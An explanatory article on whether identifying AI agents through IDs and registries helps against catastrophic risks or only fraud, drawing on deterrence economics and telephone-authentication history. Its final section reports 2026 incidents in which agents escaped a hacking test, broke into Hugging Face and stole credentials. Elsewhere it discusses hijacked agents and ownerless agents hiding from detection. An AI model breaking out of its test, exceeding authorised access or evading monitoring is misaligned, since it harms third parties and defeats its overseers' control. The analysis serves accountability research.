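# Does identifying AI agents help against catastrophic risks or only against ordinary misuse?

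## What is agent identification, and what counts as a catastrophic risk?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or paying for things. Agent identification means giving agents identifiers that other people can verify, and keeping a record of who is responsible for each one. The idea borrows from older systems such as aircraft tail numbers, which inspectors use to look up maintenance histories, and serial numbers on kettles, which manufacturers use to recall faulty batches. Agents have no settled equivalent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the question "Which AI Did It?", which a court has to answer before it can hold anybody responsible.

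Supporters of agent identification hope it will reduce ordinary harm, such as scams, spam and botched purchases. They also hope it will protect against disasters, in which an agent escapes from the company that built it, copies itself from machine to machine, or helps somebody attack a great many people at once. A scheme could work well against scams and do almost nothing about disasters, so it matters exactly what an agent ID is and what it can do.

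### What an agent ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent ID as containing two parts. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one agent. The attributes are any information that someone dealing with the agent might want, such as its past incidents, its safety test results or the instructions it runs under. The ID can hold this information or link to it. The paper tentatively suggests that deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, attach a system card (a document describing the system and its testing), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

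The simplest identifier in their scheme has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. Every copy of a system shares the first part, while the second identifies a single instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an instance to an operating system process, which is one run of a program and has its own number.

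An investigator would learn very little from the model's name alone, because one instance may be booking a hotel while another instance of the same model is obeying hostile instructions it picked up from a web page. Existing labels don't reliably separate the two. A user account distinguishes one customer's agents from another's, but doesn't distinguish between agents of the same customer. An API token, the key that software presents when it calls a service, usually means nothing to the next service the agent uses. Anyone can copy a plain name typed into a request.

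Instances are hard to label, however. Regenerating an answer in a chat creates a new instance under Chan and colleagues' definition, and a user can break the link between two sessions by pasting the text of one into the other. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware.

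Because agents can be copied, split and merged, Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. "Thick" identity picks out the agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could reward or punish them directly. Proposals for registering agents are mostly meant to establish thin identity, which is easier but still requires telling agents apart well enough to avoid holding one agent's owner responsible for another agent's acts.

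### Adding a responsible person

An identifier on its own points to software, and nobody can sue or arrest software. Identity binding connects the agent to a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* divides this into two steps: authenticating a legal identity, which means checking that the person or company is who they claim to be, and then linking that identity to an agent or to its actions. An authorised body can keep the link private and release it only when, for example, a court asks for it.

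A registry is the body or database that records which principal each agent ID is linked to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, distinguishes an identifier, which establishes that an AI agent was involved in an activity, from registration, which also leads to the legal person answerable for it. That person may not be the only one responsible. If an employee's agent does damage, the manager who reviewed its work and the firm may share responsibility, so an inquiry would need to look beyond the agent's binding to the employee.

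### Following one trace

Tracing means finding out which agent did something and who is responsible for it. In an invented case, adapted from a scenario in *IDs for AI Systems*, a user tells an agent to phone pensioners and pose as their bank. The agent runs at a deployer, Larkfield, and has the ID `larkfield-3:a7f09c`. To make more calls, it starts several sub-agents. One of them runs at a second deployer, Orrin, and has the ID `orrin-1:55d2e8` and a link to its parent agent.

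1. The Orrin sub-agent asks a telephone company for a line. The company demands an ID, checks it and stores it in the record of the call.
2. A victim complains. The company finds the call in its records and gives the ID to the police.
3. The police take the ID to Orrin, or to a registry if one exists, which matches the string to its own entry.
4. With a warrant, the police read Orrin's logs. These show what the sub-agent did, and the link to `larkfield-3:a7f09c`.
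5. Larkfield's logs contain the original instructions and the account that gave them. If Larkfield checked who its customer was, the account leads to a person.

Every step relies on a record that somebody kept before anything went wrong, and the ID only links those records. If the trace leads to an account opened with a stolen card, it does little to help find the user. The trace can also fail at the start if the telephone company doesn't ask for an ID or the user runs the agents on a private machine. Even when everything works, Chan and colleagues say that IDs might only save time in this scenario, because the police could instead ask internet providers to track the network addresses behind the calls.

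The trail is weakest where it passes from Orrin to Larkfield. *Who Sent This Agent?*, a blog post by the identity software company SpruceID, argues that one provider can easily connect its own agents to its own customers, but a chain running through several vendors may end at an API key with no accountable person behind it. The company has an interest in saying so, but the observation fits the example. Without the parent link, the trail would stop at the account the Larkfield agent had used at Orrin.

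### When an ID deserves trust

Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before the telephone company can rely on the ID it receives. The ID must be the one its author created, the claimed author must be the real author, the ID must belong to the agent that presents it, and the company must trust the author. They add that even these may not be enough.

Three attacks correspond to the first three conditions:

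| Attack | What the attacker does | Existing technology that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Alters a genuine ID on its way to the recipient | Encrypted connections, as websites use already |
| ID spoofing | Makes up an ID and passes it off as Larkfield's | A digital signature, which only Larkfield can produce and others can check |
| Instance spoofing | Takes a genuine Larkfield ID and uses it for a different agent | Binding the ID cryptographically to each output of the agent |

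Instance spoofing deserves the most attention because the ID really is Larkfield's and its signature will pass inspection, but the person it leads to may be innocent. Chan and colleagues warn that users could be falsely accused and have no means of showing that the ID system failed. They advise investigators never to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

They leave aside whether an ID's author is trustworthy and whether what the author writes is accurate. Even a fully verifiable ID can contain outdated information. They note that by April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

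Even a signed credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, and an attacker can inject new instructions into an agent without changing its credentials. A hijacked agent would therefore still present a valid ID, which may help an investigator afterwards but gives the bank or telephone company little warning at the time.

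### The August 2026 workshop design

On 8 and 9 August 2026, twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry met to work on infrastructure for AI agents. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, hosted the meeting with the Center for AI Safety. She published the resulting design with Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu, who work at the Center (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

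The design uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. An agent gets one by registering with a third-party registry, which links the identifier to a principal. Anyone who deals with the agent sees the identifier, but it reveals nothing about the person behind the agent. To learn who that person is, they must apply to the registry, much as the police look up a licence plate. This separation is meant to address the objection that agent IDs would let every business track every user.

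The term "pairwise" comes from online login systems. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a pairwise identifier as one that an identity provider generates for use at one specific service. If the workshop's identifiers follow that definition, a bank and a telephone company dealing with the same agent would hold two unrelated strings, and could not tell by comparing them that the agent was the same. NIST's *Privacy Considerations* cautions that tracking is still possible through other information that services share.

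The licence plate comparison is slightly misleading here because every road camera reads the same plate, whereas a pairwise identifier would be different at each service. Only the registry would be able to tell that ten odd requests at ten services came from one agent. This hardly matters for a fraud at a single bank, but it matters a lot for an attack spread over hundreds of services. In the published design, the registry responds to requests and has no stated duty to look for patterns.

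The identifier links to an "agent profile", which the agent registers in advance. The standard fields would include a bill of materials (the models inside the agent, the evaluations they have undergone and the agent's provider), the principal's identity, what the agent may do, and who approved that scope. Other fields could vary by industry. A service may ignore identity, check only that an identifier exists, or query parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and disclose it through due process if the agent caused harm.

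Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation or a new government body. They also want stricter requirements for riskier activities, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. How well this works depends largely on how many businesses become gatekeeping services, which refuse or limit agents without a valid ID. Where checking remains optional, an undeclared agent (one that carries no ID or passes for a human user) can use a business that does not check.

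In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (November 2025) reviewed proposals for secure agent identities, identifiers for single instances, and permission systems with logs that an auditor can check. They found it too early to assess whether these would be effective or practical at scale, and listed cost, integration with existing systems, and resistance to tampering or circumvention as open problems.

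The 2026 literature gives only modest grounds for updating it. In an April review of about 80 sources, Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. According to figures they cite, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which can't be used on their own to distinguish one agent from another. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) included traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but it still lists infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents as a research priority.

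### Catastrophic risk and ordinary misuse

"Catastrophic" is a word that people stretch, so a legal threshold is useful. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, contains one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

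- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes some risks, including those from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and those from the federal government's lawful activity.

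Hadfield and colleagues describe the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a cyberattack carried out autonomously. California's list includes such conduct, but an incident is a catastrophe only if the harm also passes the threshold. Smaller break-ins can still provide evidence of how tracing would work in a larger one.

Ordinary misuse covers harm below the catastrophic threshold, such as a faked bank call, an agent that floods a forum, or a purchase nobody wanted. Fifty thousand separate frauds of $20,000 each would total $1 billion, but they would not meet the California definition unless they counted as a single incident, and the law's list of definitions does not explain how to count incidents. The distinction still makes sense for judging agent IDs, because investigators have many chances to learn from early frauds and catch the culprit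 before later ones, while a single attack on the same scale may give them no such chance.

The California definition is too narrow for this purpose in one respect, because it covers only "frontier models", those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If an agent built on a smaller model killed 60 people, the statute would not apply, even though the harm would be just as great and the task of a register of agents would be the same. The definition's threshold of harm is therefore worth keeping without its threshold of computing power.

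### Deterring, detecting, tracing and stopping

Advocates of agent IDs often promise "accountability", which can cover deterrence, detection, tracing and stopping. Deterrence means that someone who might misuse an agent holds back for fear of being found. Detection means noticing that an agent is doing harm, preferably in time to act. Tracing, as in the telephone case, means establishing which agent was responsible and who answers for it. Stopping means ending the agent's activity.

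Only tracing follows fairly directly from having an ID and a registry. Detection requires someone to watch what agents do, so *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as complementary measures. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly places IDs under "attribution" and the detection and remedy of harm under "response".

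Stopping an agent requires control over it. If an agent's ID is revoked, meaning declared invalid, services that check IDs can turn the agent away, but it keeps running until someone who controls the machine shuts it off. An ID can make that person easier to find. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a shopping agent that malfunctions and starts to spam forums and overload websites. Each website could cancel the agent's API token, but that wouldn't keep it off other websites. With an ID, several websites can report the same agent to its deployer, who can shut it down, though Chan and colleagues concede that the deployer might not respond.

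The value of each of the four jobs also depends on the size of the harm. After a fraud, a successful trace can lead to a refund and a conviction. After a catastrophe, it can still lead to a conviction and perhaps prevent a repetition, but it cannot undo the deaths. Anyone arguing that IDs reduce catastrophic risk therefore has to show that IDs would deter the attempt, reveal it in time, or help to stop it.

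### Four kinds of dangerous agent

How much an ID can help depends heavily on who is behind the agent and whose machines it runs on. Four cases cover most situations.

| Case | Who could cut the agent off | Where a successful trace ends |
|---|---|---|
| A known company's agents escape or fail | The company, as long as they still depend on its systems | At the company |
| People misuse a hosted model | The model's provider | At one of the provider's customers |
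| People misuse an open-weight model on their own machines | The users themselves | At a person, but without help from a model provider's logs |
| Ownerless agents | Whoever owns the machines they occupy, after noticing them | At a former owner, or at nobody |

A company's escaped agents are rogue agents, meaning they do things no authorised person has permitted, but the company is still responsible for them. In the Hugging Face breach, investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI. People use a hosted model through its provider's servers, so the provider can, at least in principle, see misuse and stop it.

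Open-weight models are those whose files anyone can download. Casper and Mindermann estimate that they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, and note that people can tamper with them and use them without oversight. A person who runs one privately doesn't need a deployer, which is the party that was supposed to issue the ID and keep the logs. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves this gap to future work, apart from suggesting an automated service that would let such users request IDs for their agents, like one that issues security certificates to websites. That service would suit honest users who want access to a bank, but a poisoner would have no obvious reason to sign up.

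An ownerless agent is a rogue agent that no person or organisation controls any longer. Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility that AIs without a human principal might try to run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure to avoid detection. There would then be nobody to bind the agent's identity to, although an old ID might still show where the agent came from. Agents can also move from one row of the table to another during an incident. For example, a company's agent starts with an obvious owner, but if it copies itself onto outside servers and the company cannot reach the copies, they are ownerless.

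## How does identification work against fraud and consumer harm?

Agent identification is most likely to help against fraud. Victims survive and can report it, courts can order repayment, and most fraudsters try again, so tracing one after several frauds can still prevent the next. If IDs achieved little against fraud, there would be little reason to expect much from them in a catastrophe.

### Scam calls and a broken shopping agent

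The trace from a pensioner's telephone to Larkfield's customer is based on a case that Chan and colleagues use to argue for IDs, although they concede that IDs might only save the police time in that case. The police could instead go through internet providers, but this is slower, might require another warrant, and works only if the telephone company recorded the agents' network addresses.

Tracing an agent to a person more quickly can make small frauds worth investigating. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, argues that even if every agent could be traced to a human, doing so would probably be neither cheap nor easy, and that when rules cost more to enforce, authorities enforce them less often and deter fewer people. A police force is unlikely to spend two weeks on warrants over a $2,000 fraud, but it might spend an afternoon. After an attack that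 killed hundreds of people, investigators would do the slow work anyway, so a quicker trace would matter mainly if the attack was still going on.

A shopping agent may malfunction by chance or because an attacker has hidden instructions in something it read. Websites could use the agent's ID to report it to its deployer. They could also warn the user, who might notice the warning and switch the agent off. Chan and colleagues therefore present IDs as a backup for users who are careless or run too many agents to watch them all. They admit that nobody knows how much disruption a malfunctioning agent would cause.

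In this case the ID helps stop the harm only because everyone involved wants it stopped. The user gains nothing from a broken shopping agent, and the deployer doesn't want its agents banned from many websites. A scammer won't help stop their own agent, which is why the telephone case needs police and warrants.

Many consumer disputes don't require an agent ID. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian decision in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger had always known which airline to pursue. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that victims who know who harmed them can use that information to sue, but when they don't know, society may have to rely on public investigators. An agent ID could therefore move some cases from the police to the civil courts, which would help people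 whose losses are too small for the police to investigate.

### Why banks, shops and payment networks want IDs

Businesses have a more immediate reason to want IDs than helping with investigations, since they have to decide whether to carry out an agent's instruction. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends three checks on each important request:

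1. Who sent the agent? The operator's digital signature should answer this.
2. What did the customer allow? The permission must cover this exact action and must not have expired.
3. Does the request stay within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible?

An ID contributes mostly to the first two. The third protects a customer when an attacker hijacks their agent, which may still carry a genuine signature and permission. It also covers undeclared agents. Loosemore expects many of these, because an agent working inside a customer's own browser can look exactly like the customer.

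Chan and colleagues would concentrate ID requirements on services that directly affect the world, such as those involving large payments or contact with humans. They don't recommend turning away every agent without an ID. A service might instead slow such agents down or limit what they can do. For example, a bank could let one check a balance but not empty the account.

Payment networks also have to settle disputes after a purchase, when a customer says that the agent bought the wrong thing or that nobody asked it to buy anything. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* calls a system that lets agents pay but has no way to resolve problems fundamentally incomplete. In June 2026 the association launched a standard intended to let agents find and verify the legal terms, consent and dispute procedure of a transaction. Google, IBM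 and the retailer Wayfair are among the founding contributors, according to the association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). The association earns its income from handling disputes, so it has an interest in the matter, but the retailers and payment companies that joined presumably have their own reasons.

Arbel and colleagues expect that people who extend credit to an agent or buy services from it will prefer registered agents, because they will want assurance of compensation. But they also list cases where this commercial pressure fails. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with it. A money launderer prefers an agent nobody can identify. Even an honest business may skip the check, because verification costs money and turns customers away. They therefore think the law should eventually make registration compulsory for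 agents that act in public. Most victims of a catastrophe would, like the pedestrian, have no chance to insist on an ID beforehand.

### What registration could add to compensation

Identifying an agent's principal does not by itself compensate victims. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register with three tiers, whose higher tiers offer more to people who deal with the agent. Basic registration assigns a unique identifier. Standard registration gives the agent a defined legal form, much as incorporation does for a company, and includes legal protections to encourage people to sign up. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees a sum for paying claims, and a Ricardian contract, a document readable by both people and software that sets out how the parties will resolve disputes.

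Suppose an agent runs an online shop, takes $400 from a customer and delivers nothing. Under basic registration, the customer has an identifier to quote in a complaint. Under full registration, the customer also has a procedure to follow and a fund to pay the claim, even if the owner has vanished. For small, frequent losses, this may well be more useful than a successful prosecution.

In July, Fortune (2026) described a proposal for Delaware to test a similar package on AI-run legal entities. Each entity would have to hold a set amount of capital and tell the people it deals with how to file a complaint. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

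Werbach hopes that registration will give insurers the information they need, and that the resulting insurance market will sustain the scheme without government mandates. But GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers largely haven't priced their exposure to agents and are increasingly excluding it from coverage. It also judges that agents' capabilities appear to be outpacing their reliability. To encourage owners to register, Werbach's scheme also offers limited liability, a cap on what an owner can lose, although courts could set the cap aside in cases of abuse. Offering this cap in exchange for registration is reasonable for a shop that might lose a few thousand dollars of other people's money, but worrying for an agent that could do a billion dollars' worth of damage.

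### When tracing deters

The economics of law enforcement gives a simple condition for deterrence. Someone who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk will refrain from a fraud if

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the probability that the authorities trace and penalise the offender, *F* is the penalty, and *g* is the gain. With a gain of $2,000 and a penalty of $50,000, the probability must exceed 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 4%. Tracing doesn't have to succeed often, provided that the penalty is real.

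Even 4% can be hard to reach, because several steps must succeed before a user is penalized. Suppose that half of all services demand an ID and keep a record, 30% of victims complain, half of the IDs lead to the true user, and the authorities penalize half of those users. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of a penalty is 3.75%, and the fraud is still profitable. If better identity checks raise the share of truthful IDs from 50% to 80%, the chance rises to 6%, and the fraud is no longer profitable. These invented figures illustrate why a modest improvement at one step can matter, and why even a perfect registry achieves nothing if nobody pursues the cases.

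False accusations weaken deterrence as well. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the condition becomes

(1 − *a* − *c*) × *p* × *F* > *g*

where *a* is the chance that a guilty person escapes after detection, and *c* is the chance that an innocent person pays. With *a* at 20% and *c* at 5%, the required probability rises from 4% to about 5.3%. The effect of *c* is less obvious than that of *a*. If criminals can steal IDs and leave honest users with the blame, honesty protects people less from punishment, so they have less reason to stay honest.

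Repeated fraud gives investigators more chances to catch the offender. If each fraud carries an independent 4% chance of a penalty, someone who commits 17 has an even chance of at least one penalty. Tracing one fraud may also uncover the others. Someone who plans a single large attack takes the risk only once.

### Why deterrence weakens as the harm grows

The condition above assumes that the offender can bear the whole penalty. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when they can't. A person with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they can't pay the other $70,000. In the paper's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

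To apply his model to a company that deploys agents, suppose that an accident would cost others $10 million and that $5,000 of monitoring would reduce its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The monitoring is socially worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $50,000. Whether the company buys it depends on the company's wealth and on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident, up to the value of its assets. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it skipped the monitoring.

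| Company's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does it pay $5,000 for monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500 | $1,000 | No |
| $600,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | Only under negligence |
| $10 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The negligence rule does better in the middle row because a company that takes proper care has no liability, which is Shavell's general result. The rule still fails with the poorest company. Traceability does not affect the figures in the table, which all assume that the victims find the company and win.

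Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* points out that economists had treated offenders who disappear and offenders who can't pay as the same problem, and proposes separating them. The distinction matters for agent IDs because they help with offenders who disappear but not with those who can't pay. In terms of the condition, an ID raises *p* but doesn't change *F*.

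For catastrophes, *F* is the bigger problem. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the ideal fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a $2,000 fraud with a 4% chance of detection, the fine is $50,000, which some fraudsters could pay. With the same 4% chance, the fine for the $1 billion of damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk is $25 billion. Even if detection were certain, the fine would be $1 billion, which a few AI companies could pay but almost no individual could.

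Shavell lists prison among the remedies because it can punish people who have no money. Prison also has a limit, since an attacker who already expects a life sentence faces no further penalty for killing another hundred people. Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may care much less about the later years of a sentence than the earlier ones. As a partial answer, they suggest raising the probability of detection for the worst acts, as when police devote extra resources to catching kidnappers who kill their victims. Good tracing could therefore still influence a would-be mass attacker who fears prison.

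The threat of a penalty would not deter a person who expects to die in the attack, or who values the destruction more than their own freedom, because their gain exceeds the penalty even when *p* is 100%. It also fails to deter an ownerless agent, but for a different reason. Pearson argues in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that the threat of losing money works only on something that persists over time, values money, and holds assets that courts can seize. An ownerless agent running on stolen computers may have no such assets. Pearson proposes refusing ownerless agents compute and payments unless they register, but concedes that this will mostly catch agents that were law-abiding to begin with. In a critical reply, *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel observes that the requirement applies directly only to the businesses the agent deals with. If the requirement works, it does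 so by denying the agent services, which doesn't depend on the agent fearing a penalty.

Compensation also fails at this scale because no fund can repay people who have died, although a bond can repay a customer who lost $400 and a large enough fund could in principle rebuild a power station.

### Remedies for offenders who cannot pay

The literature offers several ways to restore deterrence, most of which require knowing who is running which agent. One is to punish the dangerous act before any harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell note that a penalty for storing chemicals in a bad tank can be smaller than a penalty for the spill, because expected harm is smaller than actual harm. A smaller penalty helps when offenders have limited assets. A fine for running a powerful agent without monitoring would follow the same logic, and an ID could help an inspector find the company responsible.

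Lawmakers could also require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that either requirement can improve decisions about risky activities, but may also undesirably exclude some poorer parties. Shavell's 1986 article illustrates the problem with a chemical plant whose expected losses are about $100,000, although an accident could cost several million. Requiring assets of $2 million would exclude operators who have less, even if they would gladly pay for the expected harm. Werbach's bond involves the same tradeoff, because a bond large enough to cover large harms would keep small firms out.

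Insurance avoids some of that, but it depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. In another of Shavell's examples, a utility worth $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less than it would with its own $200 million at stake. Incident histories attached to agent IDs could give insurers some of this missing information. This is perhaps the best argument for using IDs to protect against large accidents, though it does nothing about an attacker who doesn't want insurance.

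### Caller authentication in the United States

American telephone companies already use a system, called STIR/SHAKEN, that is close to the one supporters of agent IDs want. It is meant to prevent spoofing, in which callers display a false number. Congress required it in 2019, and companies have been deploying it for roughly five years (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*).

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US communications regulator, describes how call authentication works. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature with its own name, the caller's number and a grade. An A means that the company vouches for both the customer's identity and their right to use the number, while a B or C means that it knows less. The company at the other end checks the signature and can use the result to decide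 whether to block the call. Companies need a certificate to sign calls, and a governance body sets the conditions for revoking it. For AI agents, the first company corresponds to the deployer and the last to the gatekeeping service.

Caller authentication shows signs of success where large carriers adopted it. The share of unwanted robocalls (automated calls) that came from the seven largest carriers fell from 8% in the first half of 2022 to 2% a year later, according to TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023), which attributes the drop to the new call signatures. However, TNS sells call-protection services, and a smaller share from these carriers doesn't show that the total number of unwanted robocalls fell. Complaints to the FCC offer some independent support. It received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls between 2020 and 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual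 Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. But the FCC also introduced call blocking, a database of providers and other measures over the same period, so the decrease can't all be credited to caller authentication.

Coverage is still poor. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 47.5% of calls arrived signed that month, the highest share the company had ever recorded. Of all calls, 33.8% had an A, 5.7% a B and 8.0% a C. TNS (2026) reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. The system doesn't work on older networks, which many small carriers still use, and robocallers have moved there. Their evolving tactics also include SIM boxing, in which a machine full of SIM cards feeds calls into the network as though they came from ordinary mobile phones (TNS, 2025).

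Call signatures turned out to be weak evidence of honesty. The FCC cites an estimate that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific robocall originators carried an A, the top grade. TNS found that 93% of signed traffic among the largest carriers also carried an A. The samples differ, but on these numbers the top grade barely distinguishes the robocall originators from the largest carriers. The companies assign the grades themselves, and one commenter told the FCC that they earn money from call volume, regardless of quality.

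Investigators learned more about how offenders adapt from tracebacks, in which an industry group follows a suspicious call from company to company until it reaches the source. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises a year of them:

- In 65% of tracebacks, the company where the call originated had signed it.
- About 75 tracebacks involved a false number with an A grade, and about 45 involved false numbers with an A from a calling platform that somebody had hacked.
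- A few companies signed calls with certificates that the authorities had already revoked.
- Some companies in the FCC's database had registered under stolen identities.
- On average, at least 30 previously unseen providers appeared in tracebacks every month.

All of these tactics could be used with agents, and the last is a particular problem for revocation because cutting off a provider achieves little if its owners can return next month under a new name. FCC (2025) similarly found that robocallers were exploiting the growing number of internet phone companies with access to telephone numbers, and tightened the conditions for that access.

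Tracing itself has been fairly effective. One company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 for 90%. According to a consumer group that the FCC quotes, repeated tracebacks identified a provider called SK Teleco as a source of scam calls, but other carriers kept carrying its traffic even though they were told each time. The problem was that other companies were unwilling to refuse a paying customer. The FCC's 2026 proposals would therefore require every carrier to vet the companies that send it calls, monitor them, and act on what it finds.

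### SIM cards and bank accounts

SIM registration comes closer to a licence plate, because the buyer of a prepaid card must show identity documents before using it. Mexico introduced a register in 2009, mainly to combat extortion and kidnapping by telephone, and repealed it three years later. The repeal alone doesn't show how the register affected crime, but an extortionist can evade any such scheme by using a card registered to somebody else. A trace would then lead to an innocent person, as it could with a stolen agent ID.

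Banks check identity more thoroughly than mobile shops, keep records for years, and must report suspicious transactions, but the results are modest by the most common measure, the share of criminal money seized. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) estimates that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably around 0.2%. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) puts the figure at about 0.1% of criminal proceeds and calculates that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered. Seizures understate the benefit because they leave out criminals who never tried to open an account and cases that investigators solved using bank records. Still, with so little seized, a great deal of criminal money probably passes through accounts with a name attached.

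Criminals recruit "money mules", who lend or rent out accounts that they opened honestly, so the bank's identity check correctly identifies the mule but not the criminal using the account. Pearson suggests that an ownerless agent could likewise pay a person to open an account for it. Chan and colleagues note that people could also lend agent IDs, or pass on what they bought with one, as adults buy alcohol for minors, but they leave open how likely or damaging this would be. Lenders would risk lasting damage to their ID's reputation, which might deter people who need it every day. That risk restrains a fraud ring more than somebody planning a single attack, because the ring has to keep finding new mules as banks close the old accounts, while the attacker may need to borrow only one ID.

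## Would identification help when a known company's agents escape or fail together?

Unlike a fraudster using a borrowed ID, an AI company whose agents escape during a test usually isn't trying to avoid being traced. It also has an office, money and detailed logs, so tracing the agents to it can lead to answers and compensation. But in 2026 several companies went weeks or months without knowing that their agents had broken into other people's systems, and some of the victims didn't know either. No reported harm from these break-ins was on the scale of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but they are the best evidence of how quickly anyone can trace escaped agents to the company responsible.

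### How Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company detected the break-in without outside help. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intrusion. It then used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. This produced a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, the keys and passwords that software uses to log in, but didn't identify the attacker. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

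The agents were OpenAI's, and they had escaped from a test of the company's models' hacking skills. The technical report that OpenAI published in August explains how the two companies worked this out:

1. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and began stopping it about five and a half hours after the alert. They saw no connection with Hugging Face.
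3. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in.
5. It added that the same outside account appeared in its evidence, along with the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's summary of a talk by OpenAI, dates the first contact to 16 July but otherwise gives the same sequence. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems and five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

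The hostname was already a crude identifier, yet the companies made the connection only when OpenAI called about stolen credentials. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why. Investigators may not have reached the hostname among thousands of events, or they may have mistaken the server for another victim. Hackers routinely attack through other people's computers, so a correct name in a log doesn't show who is to blame. The agents here had also worked through a container (a walled-off computing space) belonging to an uninvolved customer of the cloud company Modal.

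OpenAI later found that on 13 May an agent in training had used somebody's publicly exposed login token to search Hugging Face for a missing file, and that on 26 May other agents had used exposed tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents misbehaving in the hacking test, but the people on call said they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An agent ID would have added little in June, because the staff already knew which test the agents came from.

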